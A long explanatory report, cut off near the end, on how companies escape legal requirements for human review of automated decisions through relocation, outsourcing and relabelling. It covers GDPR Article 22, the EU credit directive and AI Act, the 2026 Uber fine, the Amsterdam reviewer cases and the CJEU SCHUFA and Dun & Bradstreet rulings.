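# How companies escape rules that require human review of AI decisions, and what could stop them

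## What human-review rules require and the three ways around them

Human-review rules are laws that require a person to review, or be able to overturn, a decision made with an automated system. They cover decisions that organisations increasingly hand to software, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant, suspending a driver from an app or denying an insurance claim. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The EU has since added rules for consumer credit and AI systems, and some American states and cities have passed rules for hiring and health insurance.

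Companies can avoid human-review rules in three ways. They can have the automated decision made in another country (relocation), buy it from another company (an outside provider), or describe it as a human decision that software only assisted (relabelling). In each case, the person affected gets much the same machine decision as before.

### Why legislatures want a person involved

The GDPR's preamble gives two reasons for human review. Under Recital 71, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, organisations should minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, adds opacity as a third reason. If nobody can trace how a system reached its result, the person affected cannot challenge it and a regulator struggles to check it. Levitina's examples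 include a tool the British Home Office used on visa applications, which treated nationality as a risk factor. The Home Office suspended it after accusations of "entrenched racism".

Lawmakers did not want to eliminate automation, though. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's privacy regulators wrote jointly, acknowledge that automation saves money and time. They also acknowledge that unconventional data can help people with no borrowing history get credit, and that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical way to sift them by hand. So the rules are meant to have a person step in while a bad decision can still be caught, and to leave the rest of the process automated.

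Whether human review works depends on the reviewer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes from earlier research that people tend to over-rely on AI advice and pass on its mistakes. Review is genuine when the reviewer has the time, evidence, competence and authority to overrule the AI. It is nominal, and protects nobody, if the reviewer signs off without examining the case or has no real power to change the result.

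### Three forms of rule

The strictest rules ban solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22, the model for such bans, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a housing benefit is a legal effect, and being refused credit, a job or a university place can be similarly significant. The Working Party reads Article 22 as a general prohibition, which binds a company whether or not anyone complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

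Whether Article 22's ban applies depends largely on whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. On the Working Party's reading, a company cannot avoid the ban by fabricating human involvement, so someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, distinguishes two roles for human intervention under Article 22. Intervention before the decision takes the case outside the ban, and intervention afterwards is a safeguard required under the ban's exceptions. A company with weak reviewers can therefore fail the same applicant both before and after the decision.

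This form of rule is under political pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states appears to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. Article 22 remains in force in the EU for now, but Britain has replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. These permit most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, which brings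 British law close to the second form.

The second form is a right to review after the decision. A recent example is the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The European Commission cited lenders' use of alternative data and the transparency of machine-learning assessments when it proposed the directive. Under Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, a consumer can demand human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and its risks, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. This right applies more widely than the GDPR's because it arises whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender gains little by arguing that software merely assisted its staff. But it helps only consumers who know about it and use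 it, and someone who simply tries another lender gets no review.

The third form applies earlier, to the people who build the software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the company that supplies a high-risk AI system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system to make decisions) must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list, but the duties for that list have been postponed to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review a particular case, so a scoring system can have an excellent override function that no one ever uses.

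### One loan refusal, from data to notice

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender collects her stated income, recent bank transactions and credit agency file. A statistical model turns this data into a score, say 487 out of 1,000. The lender's software compares the score with a cut-off of 520 and recommends refusal. At the sign-off step, an employee confirms the refusal or the system sends it through automatically. The applicant then receives a notice.

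A ban like the GDPR's applies at the sign-off. If no one with real power over the result is involved at that point, the decision is solely automated, and the lender needs one of the three exceptions. The right to review applies after the notice, when the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. The design duty covers the score and the recommendation. It applied long before her application, when the provider decided what an employee would see on the screen and whether that employee could override it.

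A company can move any of the three middle steps abroad. The lender sends the applicant's data to a foreign affiliate, which runs the model, perhaps has its own staff sign off, and sends back only the refusal. Yew and colleagues sketch a version of this for the AI Act, with people outside the EU placed between the machine's output and the European customer. But the first and last steps stay where the applicant lives, because the data has to come from her and the notice has to reach her, and a court there can apply local law on the basis of those steps. In one case, Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply because the conduct took place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the claim because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

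A company can also have an outside provider compute the score and make only the recommendation itself. For example, a credit agency computes the 487, and the lender applies its cut-off. The agency can then argue that it refused nobody, and the lender can argue that it did not decide by machine if one of its employees signed the letter. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a note on a dispute over the German credit agency SCHUFA, describes this arrangement. A bank gave the agency's score heavy weight, and a bank employee made the final refusal. If both arguments succeed, the applicant has no one to ask for a review, even though a machine effectively decided her case.

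The split does not always work. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled on an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. It held that Article 22 covered both the supplier and KSV1870, the agency whose score had been decisive. The case was easy in one respect, because the supplier had not put an employee at the end of the process.

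Relabelling changes only the sign-off. The lender adds an employee, or gives an existing one a new title, and calls the machine's output advice. If genuine review takes 20 minutes per refusal and staff cost €30 an hour, reviewing 100,000 refusals a year costs €1 million, while having an employee spend 30 seconds confirming each one costs €25,000. Either way, the refusal carries an employee's name, so an outsider can't tell which happened. A regulator has to ask for information that the letter doesn't show, such as how long reviewers spend, which documents they open and how often they reverse the machine. Even then, a low reversal rate could mean either that reviewers are idle or that the model is accurate.

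How much a company can gain from relabelling depends on the wording of the law. If a rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a small amount of real human influence takes a decision outside it. A looser trigger, such as the credit directive's "involves", leaves almost nothing to gain. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has promoted policies that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A company that collates many signals for a recruiter could then argue that no single signal controlled the decision.

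Companies can also combine these routes. For example, a lender can buy its credit scores from a provider abroad and pay a contractor's staff there to approve the refusals. A regulator then has to decide whether its rules apply abroad, who is responsible for the decision, and whether the review was good enough before it can help the applicant.

### Arbitrage and avoision

Legal writers use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for changing how an activity is arranged, but not its substance, so that a lighter rule applies. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast and selling the same cargo to the same buyers. Marwala expects AI developers to move in the same way when one country's safety requirements seem too heavy, but the opinion piece gives no data on how many have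 done so.

Avoision is a narrower idea. The word combines "avoidance", which is lawful, and "evasion", which is not, and refers to conduct between the two that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues, who apply the idea to the AI Act, include a strategy in their catalogue only if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and benefits the company, for instance by costing less than compliance.

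The second test separates avoision from the ordinary use of an exception. A lender that obtains an applicant's explicit consent, decides by machine and offers her a real person on request has chosen a less demanding part of Article 22. This does not defeat the law's purpose, because the legislature wrote that part for exactly such cases.

The first test is harder to apply than it looks. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each refusal and cannot change any of them, the decision is still solely automated on the Working Party's reading. Unless one of the exceptions applies, the lender has broken the law, and the difficulty is proving it. Avoision begins with less clear cases, such as an employee who has written authority to overrule the score, three minutes per file, and a screen that shows the score and little else. A lawyer could defend this as meaningful involvement, but a court might well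 disagree and find that the lender had been in breach all along. The legality of much of what companies do at the edge of these rules is similarly unsettled until somebody litigates.

Nobody yet knows how common avoision is. Yew and colleagues concede that little documentation exists for the AI Act because the law is so new, and they rely on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that did not meet the legal definition. Such precedents make the strategies plausible but do not show how many loan refusals avoid the rules in similar ways.

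### How to count what escapes

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation often moves harm to other organisations or countries, which looks like success to anyone who watches only the regulated part. The paper does not measure this displacement. One way to measure it is the leakage rate, which is the rise in unreviewed decisions outside a rule's reach divided by the fall in unreviewed decisions inside it.

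Say a new rule cuts unreviewed loan refusals inside its reach by 600 a year, and 180 reappear outside. The leakage rate is 180 ÷ 600, or 30%, and the net gain is 420. A regulator who counted only at home would report 600. At a leakage rate of 100% the rule would have moved the problem and reduced nothing, and above 100% it would have made matters worse, which could happen if a foreign provider, once set up, automated more cases than the lender ever had. (The escape share, meaning the share of all decisions in a market that have left the rule's reach, is a separate measure.)

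Nominal review has to count as no review. Otherwise, if all 180 escaped through relabelling, the lender would record 600 refusals as newly reviewed and no leakage. Both the rise and the fall should include only changes that the rule caused. If 50 of the 180 would have gone abroad anyway because a foreign supplier was cheaper, they come out of both figures. The rate then drops to 130 ÷ 550, about 24%, and the net gain stays at 420. Estimating those 50 is usually the hard part, because it requires knowing what lenders would have done without the law.

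A company escapes a rule when it keeps earning from the people the rule protects and keeps deciding about them by machine, but the rule no longer covers those decisions. Of the 600 cases, the lender introduced genuine review in 250, dropped the scoring tool and had staff decide from the file in 170, and sent 180 to the affiliate abroad. The 170 are honest exits because no automated decision remains for anyone to review, so they count toward the fall but not toward the leakage. A lender that stops lending in the country altogether also makes an honest exit, since the machine no longer refuses anyone there. That may hurt borrowers, and the harm should be counted against the rule.

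Some cases are hard to sort. A lender might have its model generate a fixed table of postcodes, incomes and cut-offs, then retire the model and use the table in ordinary software. Yew and colleagues describe such designs as a possible way to avoid the AI Act's definition of an AI system. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, so it would still apply to the lender.

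## Uber's automated driver suspensions in Europe

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from its app with no human review. It is the largest penalty any regulator has imposed for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR. Three years earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined cases in which Uber employees did review the software's findings, and the court saw little sign that their reviews made any difference.

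### What Article 22 means for a platform

The GDPR lets a platform score and remove its drivers, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Article 22 prohibits only removals decided by software alone, unless an exception applies. Ending a driver's contract is a legal effect under that article, and cutting off a driver's income, even temporarily, can be a similarly significant effect.

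The exceptions are narrower than they seem. To use the contract exception, Uber would have to show that automated decisions are necessary for its contract with the driver. Europe's privacy regulators do not consider them necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Consent has to be explicit and freely given, and it is hard to claim that drivers consent freely when those who refuse cannot work. The remaining exception requires a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people it affects. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

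Even under the GDPR's contract or consent exception, a driver can demand that a person review an automated decision, according to a UK Human Rights Blog (2021) post on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. The right to a review is of little use without this information, because a driver who does not know that a decision was automated has no reason to ask for a person to review it.

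### The complaint, the fine and Uber's reply

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to how little Uber told them, to its transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform. The case went to the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Other drivers joined the complaint until there were 171, or 172 according to the AP's *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), an earlier decision on the same complaint. The AP received a supplementary complaint in January 2021 and told Uber in April that it had opened an inquiry into the data transfers.

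The AP dealt with the grievances one at a time. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the transfers. On 17 August 2026, more than six years after the first complaint, it fined Uber for the automated deactivations, and it announced the fine four days later.

The decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily blocked a driver's account when the data pointed to fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed the account permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough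 about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the Board, and has appealed against the fine.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that would inflate a fare and trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. Both can have innocent explanations. A driver who left the suggested route to avoid roadworks could, in principle, lose a night's income before anyone asked the driver why. Passengers also score each trip from 1 to 5, and the AP's 2024 decision records that an average below 4.5 could at one time lead to a driver's exclusion.

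Uber calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Uber also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026) reports a weaker claim in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. The appeal may have to settle which account is right.

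Uber's other argument is that few drivers were harmed. It says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At that rate, it would have deactivated 630 drivers from 2018 to 2022, and the fine would be about €1.3 million per driver. But the 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which could be far more numerous. The AP has not published its own count, as Rijo notes, so nobody outside the case can say how many drivers the fine covers.

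Uber's argument about brief suspensions may be its better one. Article 22 applies only to significant effects, and an account restored within an hour affects a driver less than one blocked for two weeks. The AP responds that a blocked driver earns nothing through Uber while the block lasts. A later reviewer can restore the account but not the lost shifts, so human review afterwards does not make up for an automatic suspension.

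Uber kept its drivers' data on its American parent's servers in the United States, but the AP still fined the parent together with Uber B.V., the Dutch company with which European drivers sign their contracts.

### How a court tested the reviewers in Krakow

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases about ride-hailing drivers, most of them from Britain. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. In the other two, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers had requested data, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that brought the cases.

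Uber argued that people, not software, had dismissed the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the program's output. The two employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance. On paper, this is much more human review than when a single employee confirms a loan refusal in 30 seconds.

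Uber did not explain to the court how its employees had influenced the result, or what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no example or figure for cases in which the risk team in Krakow had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on that conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Krakow is in the EU, so the team's location raised no doubt about whether the GDPR applied.

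Uber's own privacy notice also did little to support its case. In the version it used at the time, Uber told people that it made automated decisions, such as deactivating users who had engaged in fraud, but it later argued in court that employees had made those decisions.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview with him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. Going by BDK Advokati's account, the court did not ask whether the interview could have changed the result.

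That standard is easy to meet. At the €30 an hour assumed for the lender's staff, a 15-minute call costs €7.50, and a company could make such calls with no intention of changing its mind. The court also found only that Uber had failed to prove that the Krakow staff did more than rubber-stamp the software's output, so a company with the same staff and better records might have won.

Even so, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Dismissed drivers see none of the review process, so most would lose if they had to prove that the review was not meaningful, whatever the reviewers in Krakow had done. The court instead expected Uber to explain its process, which made it riskier for companies to label automated decisions as human ones if they cannot document what their reviewers do.

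The same judgments also leave companies a reason to relabel automated decisions as human ones. When the drivers asked for an explanation, the court held that the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions applies only if they are solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, a company that persuades a court that a person was involved escapes both the ban and this duty to explain, which leaves the driver with less information to challenge that claim.

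The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers who won which factors led to the decisions and roughly how much each one counted, rejecting its argument that trade secrets justified telling them nothing. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to follow the order in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, which were accruing at €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU.

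### One regulator for the whole EU

DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection* explains that a company that processes personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main office. Under this one-stop-shop procedure, the lead regulator investigates and drafts a decision. Regulators in the other countries concerned can object to the draft, and if the lead regulator rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. In Uber's case, the French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch regulator, the AP, on the checks and the evidence and then examined the draft.

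Critics say this lets a company choose its regulator by deciding where to put its European headquarters. A country that wants to attract those headquarters has a reason to be lenient. Critics have focused mostly on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European base.

The Uber case is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that companies avoid large fines by choosing which country regulates them. Whatever its reasons for choosing the Netherlands, Uber received the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The Irish regulator imposed the largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, and fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over its use of location data.

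But large fines are poor evidence that a regulator is strict, because they don't account for complaints it dropped or never opened. Regulators in other countries can also object to a draft decision, so a large fine may partly result from their pressure. A better comparison would be how long each regulator takes to handle similar complaints and how many it upholds.

The Dutch regulator, the AP, was slow. The French drivers waited six years for a first decision on their suspensions, and an appeal will add to that. A slow regulator can help a company as much as a lenient one, because the company keeps its money and can continue the same practices in the meantime. The delay doesn't necessarily mean the AP favoured Uber, since it issued three decisions from the complaint and had to coordinate with other regulators. We also can't know whether the CNIL would have been quicker alone.

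The procedure still had one clear advantage for the drivers, who complained at home, in French, about a Dutch company and its American parent and got an outcome that binds both. A lead regulator makes it harder for a group to use its corporate structure to avoid responsibility, at least inside the EU.

### What the delay does to deterrence

A fine can deter a company from skipping human review if it expects to lose more from the fine than it would save by doing so. A fine that would come years later, and may never come, counts for less than the announced amount. The table converts Uber's fine into an expected cost for each year of the conduct. All the figures in the middle column are assumptions.

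| Step | Assumption | Cost per year of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the €824.99 million over the conduct | Five years, 2018 to 2022 | €165 million |
| Discount for the wait | 8% a year for nine years, from mid-2020 (the middle of the conduct) to payment in mid-2029, with no interest during the appeal | €82.5 million |
| Multiply by the chance of detection and a fine | One in four | €20.6 million |

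Assuming four years of conduct instead of five would make the first figure €206 million and raise the others in proportion. The 8% represents what the company could earn by investing the money elsewhere. The one-in-four chance is a guess. This case depended on drivers who found each other, an organisation willing to complain for them and a regulator that kept going. Those three conditions may never occur together for other automated decisions.

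On these assumptions, the delay halves the fine, and the chance of escaping detection cuts the remainder by three-quarters. The €20.6 million left is still large compared with the cost of reviewers. At €10 per genuine review, the cost of 20 minutes of an employee's time in the loan example, it would pay for about two million reviews a year. Genuine review for the 126 drivers Uber counted in 2021 would have cost €1,260.

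But wages may not be the main cost. Software can block a driver suspected of fraud immediately, whereas waiting for a human reviewer lets any fraud continue. Suppose a platform has 100,000 suspected cases a year and loses €200 in fraudulent fares per case while waiting for review. Review then costs €21 million a year, including wages, and skipping it becomes slightly profitable even with the prospect of a fine of this size. A platform with these costs would have a strong incentive to make its reviews cheaper, quicker and more superficial.

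The way regulators calculate fines offsets part of what a company gains from delay. The GDPR caps such a fine at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and the AP used Uber's turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion, instead of its turnover at the time of the conduct. The fine was about 1.85% of the 2025 figure, or 46% of the maximum. If a company's turnover, and the fine with it, grows by 8% a year and the company discounts future payments at the same rate, it gains nothing by dragging out the investigation. After the decision the amount no longer grows, so delaying payment by three years through an appeal cuts the real cost by about a fifth at the same discount rate. The court might also reduce the fine, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines.

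All of this assumes that the company could foresee the fine. Uber could not have done so in 2018, when the AP fined it only €600,000 in another matter. Any deterrent effect of the 2026 fine will be on other companies or on later decisions, and a large reduction on appeal would weaken it.

Claims for damages could add to the cost. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Another claim, in Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, is on behalf of drivers in seven countries and applies Article 22 to the software that sets their pay and allocates their rides. The foundation's economists provisionally estimate that the 48% of drivers in their Dutch sample whose hourly earnings fell lost an average of €7,508 a year. No court has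 accepted this estimate, but if it held for 10,000 drivers, Uber would owe about €75 million for each year, nearly as much as the discounted fine.

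## A credit score made by one company and used by another

Uber both ran the fraud software and closed the accounts, so a blocked driver knew which company to complain about. When a bank refuses a loan because of a credit agency's score, each company can deny that it made an automated decision, and if both are right, Article 22 covers neither of them.

The applicant is also left without an explanation. The bank may have to explain its refusal but does not know what went into the score. The agency does not have to explain the score because it did not make the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed much of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

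### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the privacy regulator of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

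Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. No one disputed the automation, because everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated. The score's effect on the applicant depended on what banks did with it, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

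A credit agency makes an automated decision when its software computes a person's score and another company "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The agency must then qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions.

The CJEU's main reason was the risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not cover it, however much it influenced that decision, and neither company could be made to explain the score. This reasoning applies whether or not companies intend to escape the rule. The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA and the banks had divided the work for that purpose, and credit agencies existed long before the GDPR.

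The judgment also makes a regulator's job easier. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court had to ask what the reviewers in Krakow contributed. Under the SCHUFA test, the automated decision is the score itself, which no person helps compute, so the bank's employee matters only indirectly. The regulator has to establish how heavily the bank relies on scores, and can check the bank's records to see how often a low score leads to a refusal. Reviewers may rarely reverse a result because they are idle or because the model is accurate, but under this test a low reversal rate is evidence of reliance in either case.

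That may be too harsh on a careful bank. If its staff study every file and agree with an accurate score 98% of the time, scores and refusals will almost always match, even though the staff may hardly have relied on the score. The bank could check this by hiding the score in a sample of, say, 500 files and seeing whether staff still refuse the applicants with low scores. The CJEU didn't need to consider such evidence because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determined the outcome.

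An agency has less control over whether its scores count as automated decisions. It can sell the same score of 487 to a bank that refuses everyone below 520 and to a bank that treats the score as one item in a long interview. The agency does the same work for both, but it makes an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second. It could make customers promise not to rely heavily on its scores, but the CJEU looked at how banks actually behaved, so a promise that they ignore should not protect the agency.

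The bank's liability is less clear. In 2025 the Austrian regulator applied Article 22 to both the energy supplier and its credit agency, but no employee had taken part in that refusal. A bank with an employee at the end of the process can still argue that only the agency made an automated decision. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would have to seek human intervention from the agency, which can correct her score but cannot grant her the loan.

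### What the agency must explain

In February 2025, the CJEU considered explanations of automated decisions in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), yet CK's credit score was good.

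The CJEU held that CK could ask Dun & Bradstreet to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, one suitable method is to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one its software produced, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

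The applicant in Lyon scored 487, below the cut-off of 520. A useful explanation might be that she had three late payments on file and would have scored 525 with only one. She could then check whether she really paid late three times. A page of coefficients would be accurate, but she could do nothing with it.

SCHUFA had relied on trade secrecy to keep its weights from OQ. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that makes this argument must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the secret against the applicant's right to know. But that right applies only when there is an automated decision, so an agency whose customers do not draw strongly on its scores does not owe applicants this explanation.

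### How far the test reaches

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 2,000 come with a score below its cut-off.

If a bank's staff override 1% of the 2,000 low scores, the bank refuses 1,980 of those applicants. The judgment settles this case, since 99% is "almost all". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* agrees that employees make no difference if they follow the score nearly every time. But a regulator should check what the 1% is a percentage of. If staff overrode 1% of all 10,000 scores, always in favour of a low scorer, the bank lent to 100 of the 2,000 low scorers, or 5%.

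With overrides at 30%, the bank refuses 1,400 low scorers and lends to 600. The CJEU found its test met where "almost all" low scorers were refused, but it set no minimum, so the judgment doesn't settle whether 70% is enough. One sensible comparison is with the refusal rate for people who score above the cut-off. If the bank refuses only 10% of them, it still seems to rely heavily on the score.

The average could also hide two different practices. The bank's staff might read the 800 applications for the largest loans, approve 600 of them, and refuse the other 1,200 applications unread, so that the score alone decides those 1,200. A court could reasonably consider that group separately, but the judgment doesn't require it to.

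The hardest case is a bank that combines scores from five suppliers, and the answer may depend on how it combines them. If the bank refuses anyone who gets less than 50 out of 100 from any supplier, each score can cause a refusal on its own, and the SCHUFA reasoning fits all five. If the bank instead requires an average of 50, an applicant with 40, 42, 45, 48 and 50 averages 45 and fails. A single supplier would have had to score the applicant 25 points higher to change the result. Each supplier can therefore argue that the bank does not draw strongly on its score, and the CJEU did not address whether a court may consider the combined influence of all five.

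The bank still makes an automated decision if its software averages the scores and sends the refusal. If an employee signs the refusal, the regulator again has to show that the employee contributed nothing of substance. A court could extend the judgment by treating the average as a score on which the bank's own employee draws strongly. But the CJEU tied its concern about circumvention to situations with three parties, and here the bank both computes the average and uses it. The applicant also still faces the original problem, because the bank can explain how it weighted the five scores but not what went into them.

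### The German exemption and the proposal to change Article 22

Credit scoring may still be lawful after the SCHUFA judgment. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permits it, as the law firm Michalsons explains. The possible exemption is paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which requires relevant data and a scientifically recognised statistical method. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this provision because it regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies create them. The CJEU added that a national exemption must include safeguards, including human intervention, and cannot override the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing.

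Without a national exemption, an agency would need the applicant's explicit consent or the contract exception. It usually has no contract with the people it scores, but the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the agency could try to rely on the applicant's loan contract with the bank.

The EU may make the contract exception easier to use. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of circumstances in which companies may decide by software alone. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, a looser test than privacy regulators now apply. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the whole change from an early draft. Their compromise text of 21 May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the right in Article 22 but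 appears to bring back the looser test for contracts. People could still demand human intervention after the decision.

Under that test, a bank could openly let software refuse applicants and offer a review to those who ask. It would have less reason to pay an employee to sign refusals unread, so banks would probably pass off fewer automated decisions as human ones. But some applicants who now get a genuine review before being refused would lose it.

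Two other parts of the package affect credit scores. Under one, the Commission wanted to let companies reject requests for access to data made for purposes other than data protection. An agency might have used this to reject a request from a borrower who wanted an explanation in order to contest a refusal. The EU's data protection authorities preferred to test whether the person making the request had an abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the May text adopts such a test.

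The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person it describes. A bank could then have sent a scoring supplier a file with no name on it, and the supplier could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its work. White reports that the member states kept the existing definition in their October negotiating position.

White's account of that position does not mention Article 22, and the position's wording may have changed since May. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that negotiations can begin only after that. A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus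 draft report* (2026).

### Britain's looser rule and the incentive to move

Britain has loosened its rules further than either EU draft would. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 there. Under the Act, companies that decide by software alone must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

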